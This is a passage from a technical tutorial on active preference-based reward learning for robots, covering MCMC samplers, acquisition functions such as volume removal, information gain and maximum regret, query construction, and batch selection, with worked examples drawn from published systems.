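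Adaptive Metropolis, which Sadigh's program uses, estimates the posterior's shape from the chain. It computes the covariance matrix Σ of the vectors visited so far and draws the steps from a normal distribution with covariance c²Σ, so the steps tend to be longer in directions where the posterior is wider. A standard choice for d features is c² = 2.4²/d, with a small constant added to the diagonal of Σ so that the steps never collapse to a line. Because the steps depend on the walk's whole history, the argument from detailed balance no longer applies directly, but the chain still converges to the posterior if the adaptation fades as the covariance estimate settles. A simpler solution is to adapt only during an initial period, then fix the covariance and discard the earlier samples.

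Log-concavity also helps, because the walk never has to cross a low-density region to get from one plausible region to another. Sadigh cites polynomial-time algorithms for sampling from log-concave distributions. But not every random walk on such a distribution is fast, and the narrow posterior above is log-concave too. Posteriors with several modes, which a later section covers, are harder to sample.

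Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) takes longer steps by using the gradient of log π, which for the logistic model is

Σ yᵢ (1 − Pᵢ) ψᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the likelihood of the i-th answer. At (0.6, 0.8) in the example it equals 0.646 × (3, −3), or (1.94, −1.94), which points towards more speed and less clearance. HMC treats w as the position of a ball rolling without friction over a landscape whose height is −log π. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion in small time steps, and accepts or rejects the end point according to how much the ball's total energy has changed. Exact motion would conserve energy, so any change is an error from approximating continuous motion by finite time steps. With accurate simulation the ball can travel far and nearly every proposal succeeds.

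The user still has to choose the size and number of the time steps. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), by Hoffman and Gelman, chooses the number by extending each path until it starts to double back. Implementations usually tune the step size during a warm-up phase.

HMC does not work easily on the unit ball because the gradient carries no information about the boundary, so trajectories cross it. One solution is to sample an unrestricted vector z and set w = z/√(1 + |z|²), multiplying the density by the Jacobian (1 + |z|²)^(−(d+2)/2). Another is to replace the uniform prior with a normal one, which changes the model slightly. For a linear reward with five features, adaptive Metropolis is simpler and usually good enough.

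### Settings in published systems

APReL, the Python library by Bıyık and colleagues, implements the whole loop in replaceable modules. The user supplies a simulation in the OpenAI Gym format and a function that turns trajectories into features. Other modules contain the query types, the response model, the posterior (which the library calls a belief), the query optimiser and the measures of success. The built-in posterior is a set of samples, but the user can substitute another representation, such as a Gaussian process. The response model can be any parametric model, and the user decides which parameters to fix and which to learn.

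APReL's *Example* applies the library to a simulated car that must back up and gain speed before it can reach a flag. The features are the car's lowest position, highest position and average speed, each scaled by its mean and standard deviation over random trajectories. The program generates ten random trajectories, which make 45 possible pairs, and asks a person ten questions chosen by information gain. The learned weights are (−0.28, 0.73, 0.62). A separate reinforcement learning agent trained on this reward reached the flag. The example is a single run by people who knew the task, so it shows how to use the library more than how well the method works.

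Those weights have length 1.00. An average of different vectors from the unit ball is always shorter than 1, so the library must rescale the mean before printing it. The rescaled mean ranks trajectories just as well, but it no longer shows how much the samples disagree, which a user can see only by looking at the samples.

The example leaves every sampler setting at its default. Judging by their names, the modules belief_models and sampling_utils in Stanford ILIAD's *aprel package* (2021) seem to contain these values. Anyone publishing results should set the values explicitly, since a new version of the library could change the defaults.

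In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the program picks a starting square in a grid each round, and a simulated expert demonstrates what to do from there. The sampler is HMC with NUTS. It starts with a step size of 0.1 and adjusts it automatically during 100 warm-up steps.

| Environment | Unknown rewards | Samples after warm-up | Samples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
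| Structured grid | 3 | 200 | 100 |
| 8 × 8 random grid | 64 | 500 | 250 |
| 10 × 10 random grid | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |

Sampling took about 5 seconds per round on the structured grid and about 5 minutes on the 10 × 10 grid, in a single processor thread. At that rate, the 150 rounds of one run on the larger grid take over 12 hours. The number of steps grew less than fourfold while the time grew sixtyfold, so most of the increase came from each step taking longer (the two grids also used different sampling methods). These times are little help in estimating how long preference learning with a linear reward would take, because the likelihood of a demonstration depends on the long-term value of every available action, whereas the likelihood of a comparison takes one dot product.

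The description of the sampler includes no acceptance rates or other convergence statistics, so it is hard to tell whether 1,000 samples were enough for 100 unknown rewards. The authors also tried variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, but found its uncertainty estimates unreliable for active learning.

### How long to run and what to keep

The early part of a chain reflects its starting point, so programs discard it as burn-in. This is still necessary when the chain starts at the posterior's peak. Under the surrogate likelihood that peak is at w = 0, where Sadigh's walk can start, but with five features only 1/32 of the unit ball's volume lies within 0.5 of the centre, so few samples fall near it.

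A better starting point is the last vector of the previous round. It is approximately a sample from the old posterior, which differs from the new one by only one factor, so the burn-in can be short. However, a chain that was stuck in one region starts the next round there. Running several chains reduces this risk. Their starting points can be old samples, drawn with probabilities proportional to the likelihood of the new answer, plus one or two draws from the prior.

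Thinning means keeping only every k-th vector. In MathWorks' *mhsample*, for instance, the settings BurnIn=100 and Thin=4 discard the first 100 vectors and keep every fourth one after that. A thousand kept samples then require about 4,100 steps. Thinning always loses some information, but often very little. Neighbouring vectors in a chain are similar, so N of them are worth fewer than N independent samples. The effective sample size is

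N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)),

where ρₖ is the correlation between vectors k steps apart. (The effective sample size in the previous section measured something else, the loss from unequal sample weights.) If ρₖ = 0.9ᵏ, a chain of 4,000 steps gives:

| Keep | Vectors kept | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| every vector | 4,000 | 211 |
| every 4th | 1,000 | 208 |
| every 20th | 200 | 157 |

Thinning saves time because the program evaluates every candidate query on every kept sample. Keeping every fourth vector makes scoring four times faster and loses almost no effective samples, while keeping every twentieth makes it twenty times faster but loses a quarter of them. Thinning makes less sense when neighbouring samples are nearly independent, as they often are with NUTS, or when scoring is fast. In the PAC apprenticeship experiments, the acquisition functions took a negligible share of the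 time, so keeping all the samples would probably have added almost no time.

One reasonable way to choose the chain length is to start from the required precision. About 200 effective samples are enough to keep the standard error of predicted probabilities to at most 0.035. With correlations like those in the table, this takes around 4,000 steps after burn-in.

### Checking the chain

The acceptance rate is the quickest check. A rate near 0% means the steps are too large, and a rate near 100% means they are too small. A rate in between doesn't prove that the chain mixes well. If the posterior is narrow in one direction and wide in another, a proposal with the same step size in every direction can have a normal acceptance rate while the chain moves slowly along the wide direction.

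Several chains from different starting points reveal more. The usual statistic, R̂, compares W, the average variance within a chain, with B, the variance of the chains' means. For long chains it is approximately

R̂ = √((W + B)/W).

If two chains give average speed weights of 0.3 and 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, then W is 0.01, B is 0.08 and R̂ is 3. R̂ is close to 1 when chains agree, and common cut-offs are 1.01 and, in older work, 1.1. R̂ and the effective sample size are worth computing for the predicted probabilities of the highest-ranked queries as well as for the weights, because the loop acts on those predictions.

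The sampler can also be tested on cases with known results. With no answers, the samples should fill the ball evenly, and their average squared length should be d/(d + 2), or 0.5 for two features. Under the logistic model, a single answer should leave this average unchanged, by the same symmetry that made the first integral ½. In the example, the samples after the answer A should average about (0.24, −0.24). A sampler will fail the length test if it redraws proposals outside the ball or accidentally uses the surrogate.

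### How bad mixing leads to redundant questions

Suppose earlier answers have left the weight vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) equally probable and almost ruled out all others. The program asks the person to compare two trajectories with equal clearance. Trajectory A is faster by 4, so ψ = (4, 0). The person picks A. This answer has likelihood 0.917 under the first vector and 0.083 under the second. Since the vectors were equally probable before, these are also their posterior probabilities.

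Several short chains, each restarted from its own last state, may not reflect this. With steps of 0.01, a chain drifts about 0.3 in 1,000 steps, but the two vectors are 1.2 apart, so half of the chains remain on the wrong side.

| | Correct samples | Unmixed samples |
|---|---|---|
| Share near (0.6, 0.8) | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Predicted probability of A if asked again | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Information gain from asking again | 0.20 bits | 0.59 bits |

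If the chain hasn't mixed since the person answered a question, the samples don't reflect the answer, even though the data include it and the density is correct. The program therefore scores the question as being as informative as it was before the answer. If that score was the highest, it still is, and the program repeats the question or asks an almost identical one.

The opposite failure is harder to notice. If all the chains are stuck near (0.6, 0.8) before the program has asked the question, every sample predicts A with probability 0.917 and the estimated information gain is close to zero. The program then never asks the one question that would test its current estimate. Instead, it gives the highest rank to queries that divide its small cluster of samples, and these queries tend to resemble one another. The samples also look as if learning had finished, so a stopping rule based on their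 spread would end the session too early.

A quick check detects the first failure. Before sampling again, take the old samples and compute the sum of P² divided by the sum of P, where P is each sample's likelihood for the answer just received. This predicts the average likelihood of that answer under the new samples. In the example it is (0.917² + 0.083²)/(0.917 + 0.083) = 0.85. If the new samples give 0.50, the sampler has failed. If they give about 0.85 and the program still repeats the question, the cause is elsewhere. There may be few pairs to choose from, as with the 45 in APReL's example, or the acquisition function may give high scores to uninformative queries. The check can't detect the second failure, because the old samples are already wrong. The program needs chains that start far apart to detect it.

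### Cost per round

Evaluating the density takes one dot product and one exponential per answer. With n answers, d features and T steps, a round takes about T·n·d multiplications. For 5,000 steps, 100 answers and five features, this is 2.5 million, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. The number of multiplications per round grows in proportion to the number of answers, so the total over a session grows with the square of the number of answers. A session of 100 answers takes only about 126 million multiplications.

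Adding features increases computation because each evaluation takes longer and more evaluations are needed. In idealised theory, the number of steps a well-tuned random walk needs grows in proportion to the number of features, d, while the number of gradient evaluations HMC needs grows only with the fourth root of d. Going from five features to 100 then makes a round take about 400 times as much computation for the random walk and about 42 times as much for HMC. Gradients are therefore worthwhile with dozens of features, and reward models with thousands or millions of parameters need the different methods described in a later section.

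## Scoring candidate questions with the samples

After each answer, the sampler produces M weight vectors, w₁ to w_M, which the program uses to score every candidate pair. For each vector wᵢ, the logistic response model gives Pᵢ, the probability that a person with those weights would pick A. The mean of these probabilities, p̄, is the program's predicted probability that the answer will be A. The two standard acquisition functions, volume removal and information gain, are both computed from these quantities, so either score requires M dot products and M exponentials per pair.

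### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues score a query by the posterior mass that its answer removes. Each sample stands for 1/M of that mass. When the person picks A, the update multiplies the mass of sample i by Pᵢ, so a fraction 1 − Pᵢ of it disappears, and across all samples the loss is 1 − p̄. When the person picks B, the loss is p̄. The program expects A with probability p̄, so the expected loss is

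p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄).

With more than two options, the score is one minus the sum of the options' squared predicted probabilities. Sadigh's version uses the smaller of the two losses instead of their expectation. It gives different scores but ranks pairwise queries the same way, because both versions rise as p̄ approaches one half.

For two options, the volume removal score depends only on p̄. A p̄ of 50% can mean that half the samples are sure of A and half are sure of B, or that every sample is undecided. Both cases get the same score, although the program can learn only from a question of the first kind.

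### Information gain

Information gain is the expected drop in the entropy of the weights. In the two-feature example, four equally likely candidate weight vectors have an entropy of 2 bits. For the query ψ = (3, −3), answer A would leave 1.11 bits and answer B would leave 1.66 bits. The predicted probability of A is 0.34, so the expected remaining entropy is 1.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits.

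That calculation needs the posterior probability of every candidate after every possible answer, which is easy with four candidates and awkward with samples from a continuous distribution. Bayes' rule offers a way round it. For any weights w and answer q,

p(w | q) / p(w) = P(q | w) / P(q),

and information gain is the average logarithm of the left-hand side. The average logarithm of the right-hand side must be the same number, and it involves only probabilities of answers. Written out, it is

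information gain = h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(Pᵢ), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how uncertain a person with weights wᵢ would be when answering, averaged over the samples. A good question has an answer that the program cannot predict but the person can give confidently. Bıyık and colleagues, who introduced this score to the loop in *Asking Easy Questions*, stress that it favors easy questions without an extra term for the user's comfort. The preference follows from the definition of information, since an answer guessed at random carries no information about the weights.

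They also suggest putting an adjustable weight on the second term. For pairwise queries, a weight of zero leaves h(p̄), which ranks queries exactly as volume removal does. A weight of one gives information gain, and a larger weight favors easier questions but sacrifices some information.

The score is an estimate with sampling error. For the query (3, −3), the four candidates contribute 1.23, 0.00, 0.37 and 0.51 bits, which average to the 0.53 above. With this spread, a score computed from 100 independent samples would have a standard error of about 0.04 bits. At that sample size, differences of a few hundredths of a bit between two quite different queries are therefore mostly noise, and the highest score out of thousands is likely a slight overestimate.

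### Four queries compared

The table shows the scores of three queries and an additional query, ψ = (4, −1), computed with the four equally weighted candidates. In the additional query, A is much faster and passes slightly closer to people.

| Feature difference ψ | p̄ | Volume removal | Program's uncertainty | Person's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), identical trajectories | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
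| (0.3, −0.3) | 0.470 | 0.498 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.013 |
| (3, −3) | 0.342 | 0.450 | 0.927 | 0.400 | 0.53 |
| (4, −1) | 0.531 | 0.498 | 0.997 | 0.465 | 0.53 |

Volume removal ranks the useless question first and the original example query last. It also gives (0.3, −0.3) and (4, −1) the same score to three decimals, even though the second yields about forty times as much information. The program's prediction of the answer is equally uncertain in both cases, but for (0.3, −0.3) the person would be unsure too, whatever their weights.

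*Asking Easy Questions* gives a more everyday example. A robot does not know which speed between 0 and 10 metres per second a person prefers, so it asks them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which splits the range in half. This question would be ideal if people always answered without error.

### Why identical trajectories win

*Asking Easy Questions* proves that identical trajectories maximise volume removal. If a query has K options, the predicted probabilities of the answers add up to one, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so the score cannot exceed 1 − 1/K. Identical trajectories make every answer equally likely under any weights, so they reach this limit, which for two options is the 0.500 in the table.

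The printed proof averages the squared probabilities over the weights, whereas the formula that the paper gives for use with samples squares the averages. Under the proof's version, the example query would score only 0.167, the pair (4, −1) would score 0.196, and identical trajectories would score higher than any other query. Under the sample formula, identical trajectories tie for the highest score with every other query whose predicted answer is exactly 50:50. The paper's own example relies on this tie. It describes one question that leaves everybody undecided and another that everybody can answer at once, with opinion evenly split, and calls both global solutions. Under the proof's version, the second question would score close to zero. The theorem still holds in a weaker form, which the 2020 journal paper by Bıyık and colleagues adopts when it calls the identical query "a global solution"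 rather than the only one.

Volume removal worked in earlier studies even though the best question under this criterion can be worthless. The 2019 paper attributes this to the optimisation problem's many local optima, saying that the solver usually stopped at one of them instead of finding the identical pair. The tie suggests a simpler reason. Many informative pairs score as highly as the identical pair, or nearly as highly, so a solver can easily return one of them instead. A third reason is that the code uses the surrogate likelihood described earlier, which gives an identical pair a score of zero.

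But nearly identical trajectories are still a problem even when an exactly identical pair never comes up. For a short ψ, the prediction p̄ is approximately ½ + w̄·ψ/4, where w̄ is the mean of the samples. A small difference between trajectories therefore guarantees a score near the maximum, while a large difference scores that high only if it divides the samples evenly. The problem is worst for the first question. Under a uniform prior over the unit ball, p̄ is exactly one half for every query, so volume removal scores all queries equally and the choice depends on sampling noise.

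Adding the answer "About Equal" helps somewhat. With δ = 1, two identical trajectories score 0.642 on volume removal, which is 96% of the 0.667 maximum for three answers, so the identical pair is no longer optimal. The pair's information gain is zero with or without the extra answer, because every weight vector predicts the same answer probabilities. These results support Bıyık's conclusion in his thesis that volume removal "is not the true objective we should be optimizing for".

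### What happened in tests

*Asking Easy Questions* compares the two scores in four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system with six state variables, a car on a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch arm reaching past obstacles. For each task, the authors drew 100 true reward vectors at random from the unit sphere and simulated the answers with the logistic model. They scaled each feature to unit variance, generated a pool of 500,000 queries from random actions, and scored the pool with 100 Metropolis-Hastings samples per round.

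Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four tasks, as measured by the alignment metric, both with and without the "About Equal" option. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to the information gain questions, where a wrong answer names the trajectory with the lower true reward. The gap was largest in the early questions, when volume removal has the least information to use. Information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection, so volume removal evidently produced harder questions than random selection did.

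A pool of random pairs will hardly ever contain an exact copy, the extreme case in the theorem, so the losses in these runs must come from near-copies and other balanced but difficult questions. An appendix repeats the comparison using an optimiser to construct the trajectories directly instead of choosing them from a pool. It covers every task except Fetch, where the search would have taken too long. Information gain again performed better.

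These simulations favour information gain in one respect, because the simulated person answers according to the same logistic model that the score uses to predict which questions are easy. If the assumed consistency is wrong for a real person, or the features are badly scaled, the estimate of ease is wrong too. The paper describes this dependence as the method's main limitation.

The user studies are a partial check. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve answered questions about a physical Fetch arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method, shuffled together, without knowing which method had chosen each question. They first ranked the features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers.

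| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| "It was easy to choose", on a 7-point scale | information gain easier in all three tasks, p < 0.005 |
| Questions whose options looked the same | fewer with information gain in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005); no significant difference reported for Fetch |
| Final trajectory closer to own preferences | information gain preferred in driving and tossing, p < 0.05; not tested on Fetch |

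The ease ratings are the stronger result, because participants rated each question without knowing which method had chosen it. The final comparison is weaker. Participants saw one trajectory optimised for each set of learned weights and rated how far they agreed that trajectory A, the one from information gain, suited them better. People tend to agree with statements put to them, and the paper does not describe a reversed version to cancel this out. The user studies show that information gain beats volume removal, but they had no group with random questions, so they don't measure how much either method improves on passive collection.

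A question that is easy to answer can still confuse the person answering it. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, argue that people watching a robot often find its informative questions arbitrary and misleading. A robot that has already learned where most of the dishes go may keep asking about odd arrangements, leading the person to conclude that it has learned nothing. They propose weighing how informative a question is against how well it reveals what the robot has learned so far. Each question then yields somewhat less information, but the approach is worth considering when the person has to decide whether to trust the robot or keep teaching it.

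A designer can also subtract a cost from the information gain of each query. One cost tested in *Asking Easy Questions* favours pairs that differ mainly in a single feature. It would choose (4, −1) over the equally informative (3, −3), because the options in (4, −1) differ mainly in speed. The same subtraction leads to the paper's stopping rule, which a later section covers.

### What the greedy guarantees cover

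Each score has a theorem about how much the greedy loop loses compared with planning ahead, but neither theorem gives much assurance about learning.

Sadigh proves a bound for volume removal that relies on diminishing returns. Each answer can only shrink the unnormalised mass at every weight vector, so a question never removes more mass later than it would have removed earlier. This property, known as adaptive submodularity, holds for every possible history of answers, so the guarantee applies to questions that depend on earlier answers. But the bound only covers the mass removed, and questions can remove mass without teaching anything about the weights. Ten questions in a row that each compare two identical options halve the mass ten times, removing 99.9% of it, while leaving the normalised posterior unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper that the bound "does not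 say much about the learning performance".

*Asking Easy Questions* claims that choosing questions greedily by information gain yields at least 1 − ε times as much information as the optimal sequence, given log(1/ε) times as many questions. Guaranteeing 95% of the information in the best ten questions would take about 30 greedily chosen ones. The theorem assumes that the queries come from a finite set and that the samples introduce no error. Its proof uses the submodularity of the mutual information between the weights and a set of answers, meaning that a question adds less information when it joins a larger set.

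This covers a set of questions chosen before any answer arrives, but not the loop, which looks at each answer before choosing again. The four candidates show why. Suppose answers are free of error. At the start, a question that separates (−0.6, 0.8) from the other three is worth 0.81 bits. Now suppose an earlier question separates (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the other two. If its answer rules out (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), two equally likely candidates remain, and the original question is now worth a full bit. If the answer goes the other way, the original question is worth nothing. Its average value has fallen to half a bit, as submodularity requires, but its value has risen after one of the two answers, which violates adaptive submodularity.

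The journal version withdraws the 2019 theorem as support for an adaptive loop, stating that information gain has no theoretical guarantee for this use because it is submodular but not adaptive submodular. The case for greedy information gain therefore rests on experiments, which are still a respectable basis.

### When the weights are not the goal

Information gain counts every bit of information about the weights equally, but a robot's owner may care only about how the robot behaves. Many weight vectors lead to the same behaviour, so questions that only tell these apart would be wasted. For example, the length of w doesn't affect the ranking of trajectories, but learning it still raises the score.

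Suppose the arm has three good movements available, along with some poor ones such as (5, 1) and (1, 1).

| Movement | Features (speed, clearance) | Best for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| fast | (6, 0) | (1, 0) |
| middling | (4, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| careful | (1, 6) | (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) |

If the answers so far have left only the weights (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), equally likely, the arm should move carefully in either case, and no more questions are needed. A method that picks questions by information gain would still keep asking, because comparing the two poor movements would gain 0.16 bits. The answer helps show whether the person dislikes speed or is indifferent to it, which could matter in another room with other movements available but doesn't change how the arm should move in this one.

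**Maximum regret**, which Wilde and colleagues proposed in 2020, goes after mistakes in behaviour directly. Regret is the reward a person loses when the program optimises the wrong weights. For each pair of plausible weight vectors wᵃ and wᵇ, the program finds the best trajectory under each, ξᵃ and ξᵇ, and adds up the regret in both directions. For a linear reward the sum simplifies, and the score is

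p(wᵃ) · p(wᵇ) · (wᵃ − wᵇ)·(φ(ξᵃ) − φ(ξᵇ)),

where p is the current posterior density, which can stay unnormalised. The program then asks the person to compare ξᵃ with ξᵇ for the highest-scoring pair. With the four candidates equally likely, the largest regret is 12.8, between (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), so the first question is fast against careful. Between (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) the regret is zero, and once only those two remain the program has nothing left to ask.

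According to *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, maximum regret finds the optimal trajectory faster than information gain does. However, the program must find the best trajectory for every weight vector it considers, so 100 samples require 100 planning runs per question. Each run takes very little compute if it only searches a fixed pool for the trajectory with the highest reward, but the method is infeasible if each run means training a reinforcement learning agent. Maximum regret is a good choice when planning is fast and the robot will work in the setting where it learned.

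**Thompson sampling** needs only two planning runs. The program draws two weight vectors at random from the posterior, plans the best trajectory for each, and asks the person to choose between them. In the example, the two draws lead to the same movement 37.5% of the time, and the program has to draw again. The method doesn't score questions to find the most useful one, but every trajectory it shows is the best one for weights the person could plausibly have. This is valuable when people have to physically experience the options, such as walking in a powered exoskeleton to judge its gait, because a deliberately poor option would be unpleasant or unsafe. Late in learning, however, the two trajectories tend to be both good and almost alike, which makes the choice hard, as it is with the questions volume removal selects.

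Lindner and colleagues take a middle course. They keep information gain but apply it to the differences between policies that might still be optimal, so uncertainty that cannot affect the choice of policy no longer counts.

### A score with a replaceable goal

*A Generalized Acquisition Function* lets the designer state what it means for two reward functions to be alike. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when the rewards given by w and w′ agree in the respect that matters. The program then prefers the question after which two random draws from the posterior should agree most. Computed literally, this would require a new set of samples for every possible answer to every candidate query. The paper uses Bayes' rule to reduce it to an expression in the current samples,

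score = Σ over answers q of E[P(q | w) · P(q | w′) · f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)],

where w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior. The values of f do not depend on the query, so the program can compute them once per round for all pairs of samples. With 100 samples there are 10,000 ordered pairs, and scoring a query takes correspondingly more arithmetic than information gain does.

Let f be 1 if two weight vectors have the same best movement and 0 otherwise. Before the first question in the example, two draws agree with probability 0.375. Asking the person to compare fast with careful raises the expected value of f to 0.63. When only (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) remain, both have the same best movement, so the expected value is 1 for every query and further questions cannot raise it.

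The paper tests three less drastic choices of f:

- The log-likelihood version checks how well one reward function predicts the answers that the other would prefer, over a chosen set of queries.
- The EPIC version uses an established distance between reward functions that ignores changes which cannot affect the optimal policy.
- The ρ-projection version compares the probabilities with which the two reward functions would choose among a fixed set of trajectories.

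Ordinary information gain is a special case, in which f is the logarithm of the posterior density.

The chosen queries and trajectories should come from the domain where the robot will eventually work, which is where the method has its clearest advantage. In all three experiments, the reward is learned in one domain and tested in another. In the first, trajectories have 15 random features, ten of which follow a different distribution in the test domain. In the second, a simulated Sawyer arm learns where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the learned reward is tested on a Jaco arm. In the third, a reward for good Reddit comments is learned on a forum for veterinary questions and tested on one for philosophy, with each comment represented by scores for sentiment, readability and relevance.

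The new scores beat information gain in every domain and on every measure the paper reports, by up to 85%. Each version usually did best on its own measure, but on the Reddit task the log-likelihood version eventually overtook the ρ-projection version on the ρ-projection measure. The paper tentatively attributes this to the greedy approximation or to some measures suiting some domains better.

Several limitations weaken these results slightly. The answers were all simulated, with about 95% of them consistent with the true reward, and even in the Reddit task the "true" preferences were 50 randomly generated weight vectors instead of real readers' opinions. The method was compared only with information gain, so the tests do not show whether maximum regret would have done as well. The domain changed in every test, so it is unclear how much the method gains when the domain stays the same. Greedy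 selection is guaranteed to be near-optimal if the average agreement is adaptive submodular, but the paper does not show that any of its three versions meets that condition.

For a linear reward with a few features and no particular task specified, information gain is still the sensible default. It requires no planner and no choice of f, and the weights it learns can be used for tasks specified later. The generalised score is worth the extra computation when the designer has trajectories from the target domain and knows that some features will vary much more there than in training. Volume removal is hard to recommend for new work, since information gain uses the same samples and likelihoods and takes about as much computation.

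## Producing the trajectories and keeping the wait short

An acquisition function only ranks the pairs of trajectories it receives. The program can construct each pair from scratch or choose it from a pool of trajectories simulated in advance. This choice affects which pairs the program can show the person and how long the person waits for them.

### Constructing a query from its controls

Sadigh's program constructs its pairs. If the system has no randomness, the starting state and the sequence of controls determine the whole trajectory. A query then consists of one starting state, two control sequences and, in her driving tasks, the movements of the other car. The program treats all these numbers as unknowns and improves them step by step:

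1. Simulate both trajectories and compute ψ and its score.
2. Use the chain rule to find how the score changes with each unknown, working back from the score to ψ, the features, the states and the controls.
3. Adjust all the unknowns with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the score from successive gradients and so usually needs fewer steps than simple hill climbing.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising.

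Only the first link in the chain depends on the posterior. For information gain, the gradient of the score with respect to ψ is

(1/M) Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) · [wᵢ·ψ / ln 2 − log₂(p̄ / (1 − p̄))] · wᵢ.

For the example query (3, −3) and the four equally likely candidates, this equals (0.07, −0.05), so the optimiser would make A even faster and bring it even closer to people. Constructed trajectories tend towards the limits of what the system can do, because bigger differences make the answers more decisive. At ψ = 0 every term is zero, so an optimiser that starts with identical controls for A and B will never change them.

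Constructing trajectories lets the program choose from the whole continuous space of them. Sadigh expected any fixed list of candidates to be ineffective in such a large space. She also wanted to ask about situations that recorded driving rarely contains, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

However, the search is difficult. The score is not a concave function of the controls, so the optimiser may stop at a local optimum. Palan and colleagues warn that both trajectories can then be uninformative even though no small change would improve the score. The number of unknowns also grows with the length of the trajectory. A seven-joint arm and 20 time steps give 280 control values across the two trajectories, before counting the starting state. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* shortened the trajectories in its test tasks to keep this search feasible, but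 the search was still too slow to use on the Fetch arm. On two other tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing an object, the method ran but learned poorly.

### Choosing from a pool

The alternative is to simulate many random control sequences once, store their features and score every pair. A thousand trajectories from the same starting state give 499,500 pairs. This method needs no gradients, so it works with any simulator or with recordings of a physical robot. The designer can also inspect the pool and remove dangerous or absurd movements before they appear in a query. Scoring every pair also finds the best one in the pool, which avoids local optima.

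A pool can cover the feature space poorly, especially when its trajectories are long. The average of 100 independent random speed commands varies only a tenth as much as a single command, so most trajectories in such a pool have a middling average speed and few pairs differ much. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* argues that pools of random movements do not scale to long tasks for a similar reason. The pool doesn't have to contain good behaviour, however, because comparisons between poor trajectories can reveal the true weights if the pairs cover the feature space well.

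Starting the optimiser from the best pair in a pool combines the two approaches. This avoids the worst local optima and takes little extra computation if the pool already exists.

### Shared starting states and feature scales

Pool-based programs usually start both trajectories in a query from the same state, as Sadigh's program does. The linear model doesn't require this, since w·ψ is defined for any two trajectories. But the planner only chooses among trajectories that start from the robot's current state, so it doesn't need comparisons between different starting states.

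Different queries can still have different starting states, but a pool with several starting states has fewer usable pairs. Dividing the thousand trajectories equally among 20 starting states leaves only 24,500 usable pairs.

A pool also makes feature scaling simple, because the program can divide each feature by its standard deviation over the pool. A program that constructs its queries can take the scale from a preliminary set of random trajectories, but the optimiser may find movements many standard deviations outside that set, and the response model will predict the answers to such queries with near certainty. In either case, the scale has to stay fixed during learning and be the same for every starting state, because otherwise the same weight would mean different things in different queries.

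### Why a sequential loop is slow

Each query depends on the previous answer, so a sequential loop makes the person wait before every query. In Palan and colleagues' user study, each wait took 45 seconds, or over 11 minutes across a session's 15 queries. One participant wrote, "I wish it was faster to generate the preference [queries]". The delay may partly explain why participants did not find the method significantly easier than giving demonstrations, which many had struggled with.

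A sequential loop also can't use several annotators at once. While one person is answering, the program has no new information, so a second person would get the same question or nothing. This matters only if the program is learning one set of weights for annotators who share roughly the same preferences. If it learns separate weights for each person, it can run one loop per person.

Batch selection solves both problems by choosing k questions from the same posterior. The program samples and searches once per batch, and several people can answer the questions in any order. But the program can't use the answers to earlier questions in a batch to choose the later ones, so it usually needs more questions in total.

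### Choosing a batch without near-duplicates

The simplest batch consists of the k highest-scoring queries in the pool. But the score changes smoothly with ψ, so the queries closest to the best one score almost as well, and the batch contains nearly the same question k times. Suppose the example pool contains these three queries, with information gains computed from the four equally likely candidates:

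| Query | ψ | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| first | (3, −3) | 0.53 bits |
| near-copy | (3, −2.5) | 0.50 bits |
| different | (5, 1) | 0.50 bits |

The near-copy scores very slightly higher than the different query before rounding, so a batch of the two highest-scoring queries would contain the first query and the near-copy. Their answers together provide 0.76 bits, compared with 0.86 bits for the first query and the different one. Repeating a question is still useful for checking whether the person answered by mistake, but less useful than asking a new one.

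Redundancy can cancel the benefit of active selection. In *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019) trained a small classifier on 150 labelled points, chosen 15 at a time. Choosing mainly the points the classifier was most uncertain about led to lower accuracy than choosing points only to be far apart, without using any labels.

Ideally, the program would choose the batch whose answers provide the most information jointly. Even after reducing the pool to its 200 highest-scoring queries, there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ possible batches of ten. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, therefore proposed three faster ways of spreading out the batch:

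- **Medoids.** Group the 200 vectors ψ into k clusters and take the medoid of each, meaning the member with the smallest average distance to the others. An average of the cluster would not work, because there may be no pair of trajectories with that ψ.
- **Boundary medoids.** Do the same, but only with queries on the outer boundary (the convex hull) of the 200 points, which tend to lie further apart.
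- **Successive elimination.** Find the two closest queries, discard the one with the lower score, and repeat until k remain.

Successive elimination always keeps the highest-scoring query, since that query never loses a comparison. Bıyık and Sadigh use this to prove a bound on the volume removed, but the proof assumes the rest of the batch contributes nothing. For batches of ten, the bound requires ten times as many questions as the bound for asking one at a time, so it gives no reason to expect batches to be efficient.

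### Balancing score and diversity with a determinant

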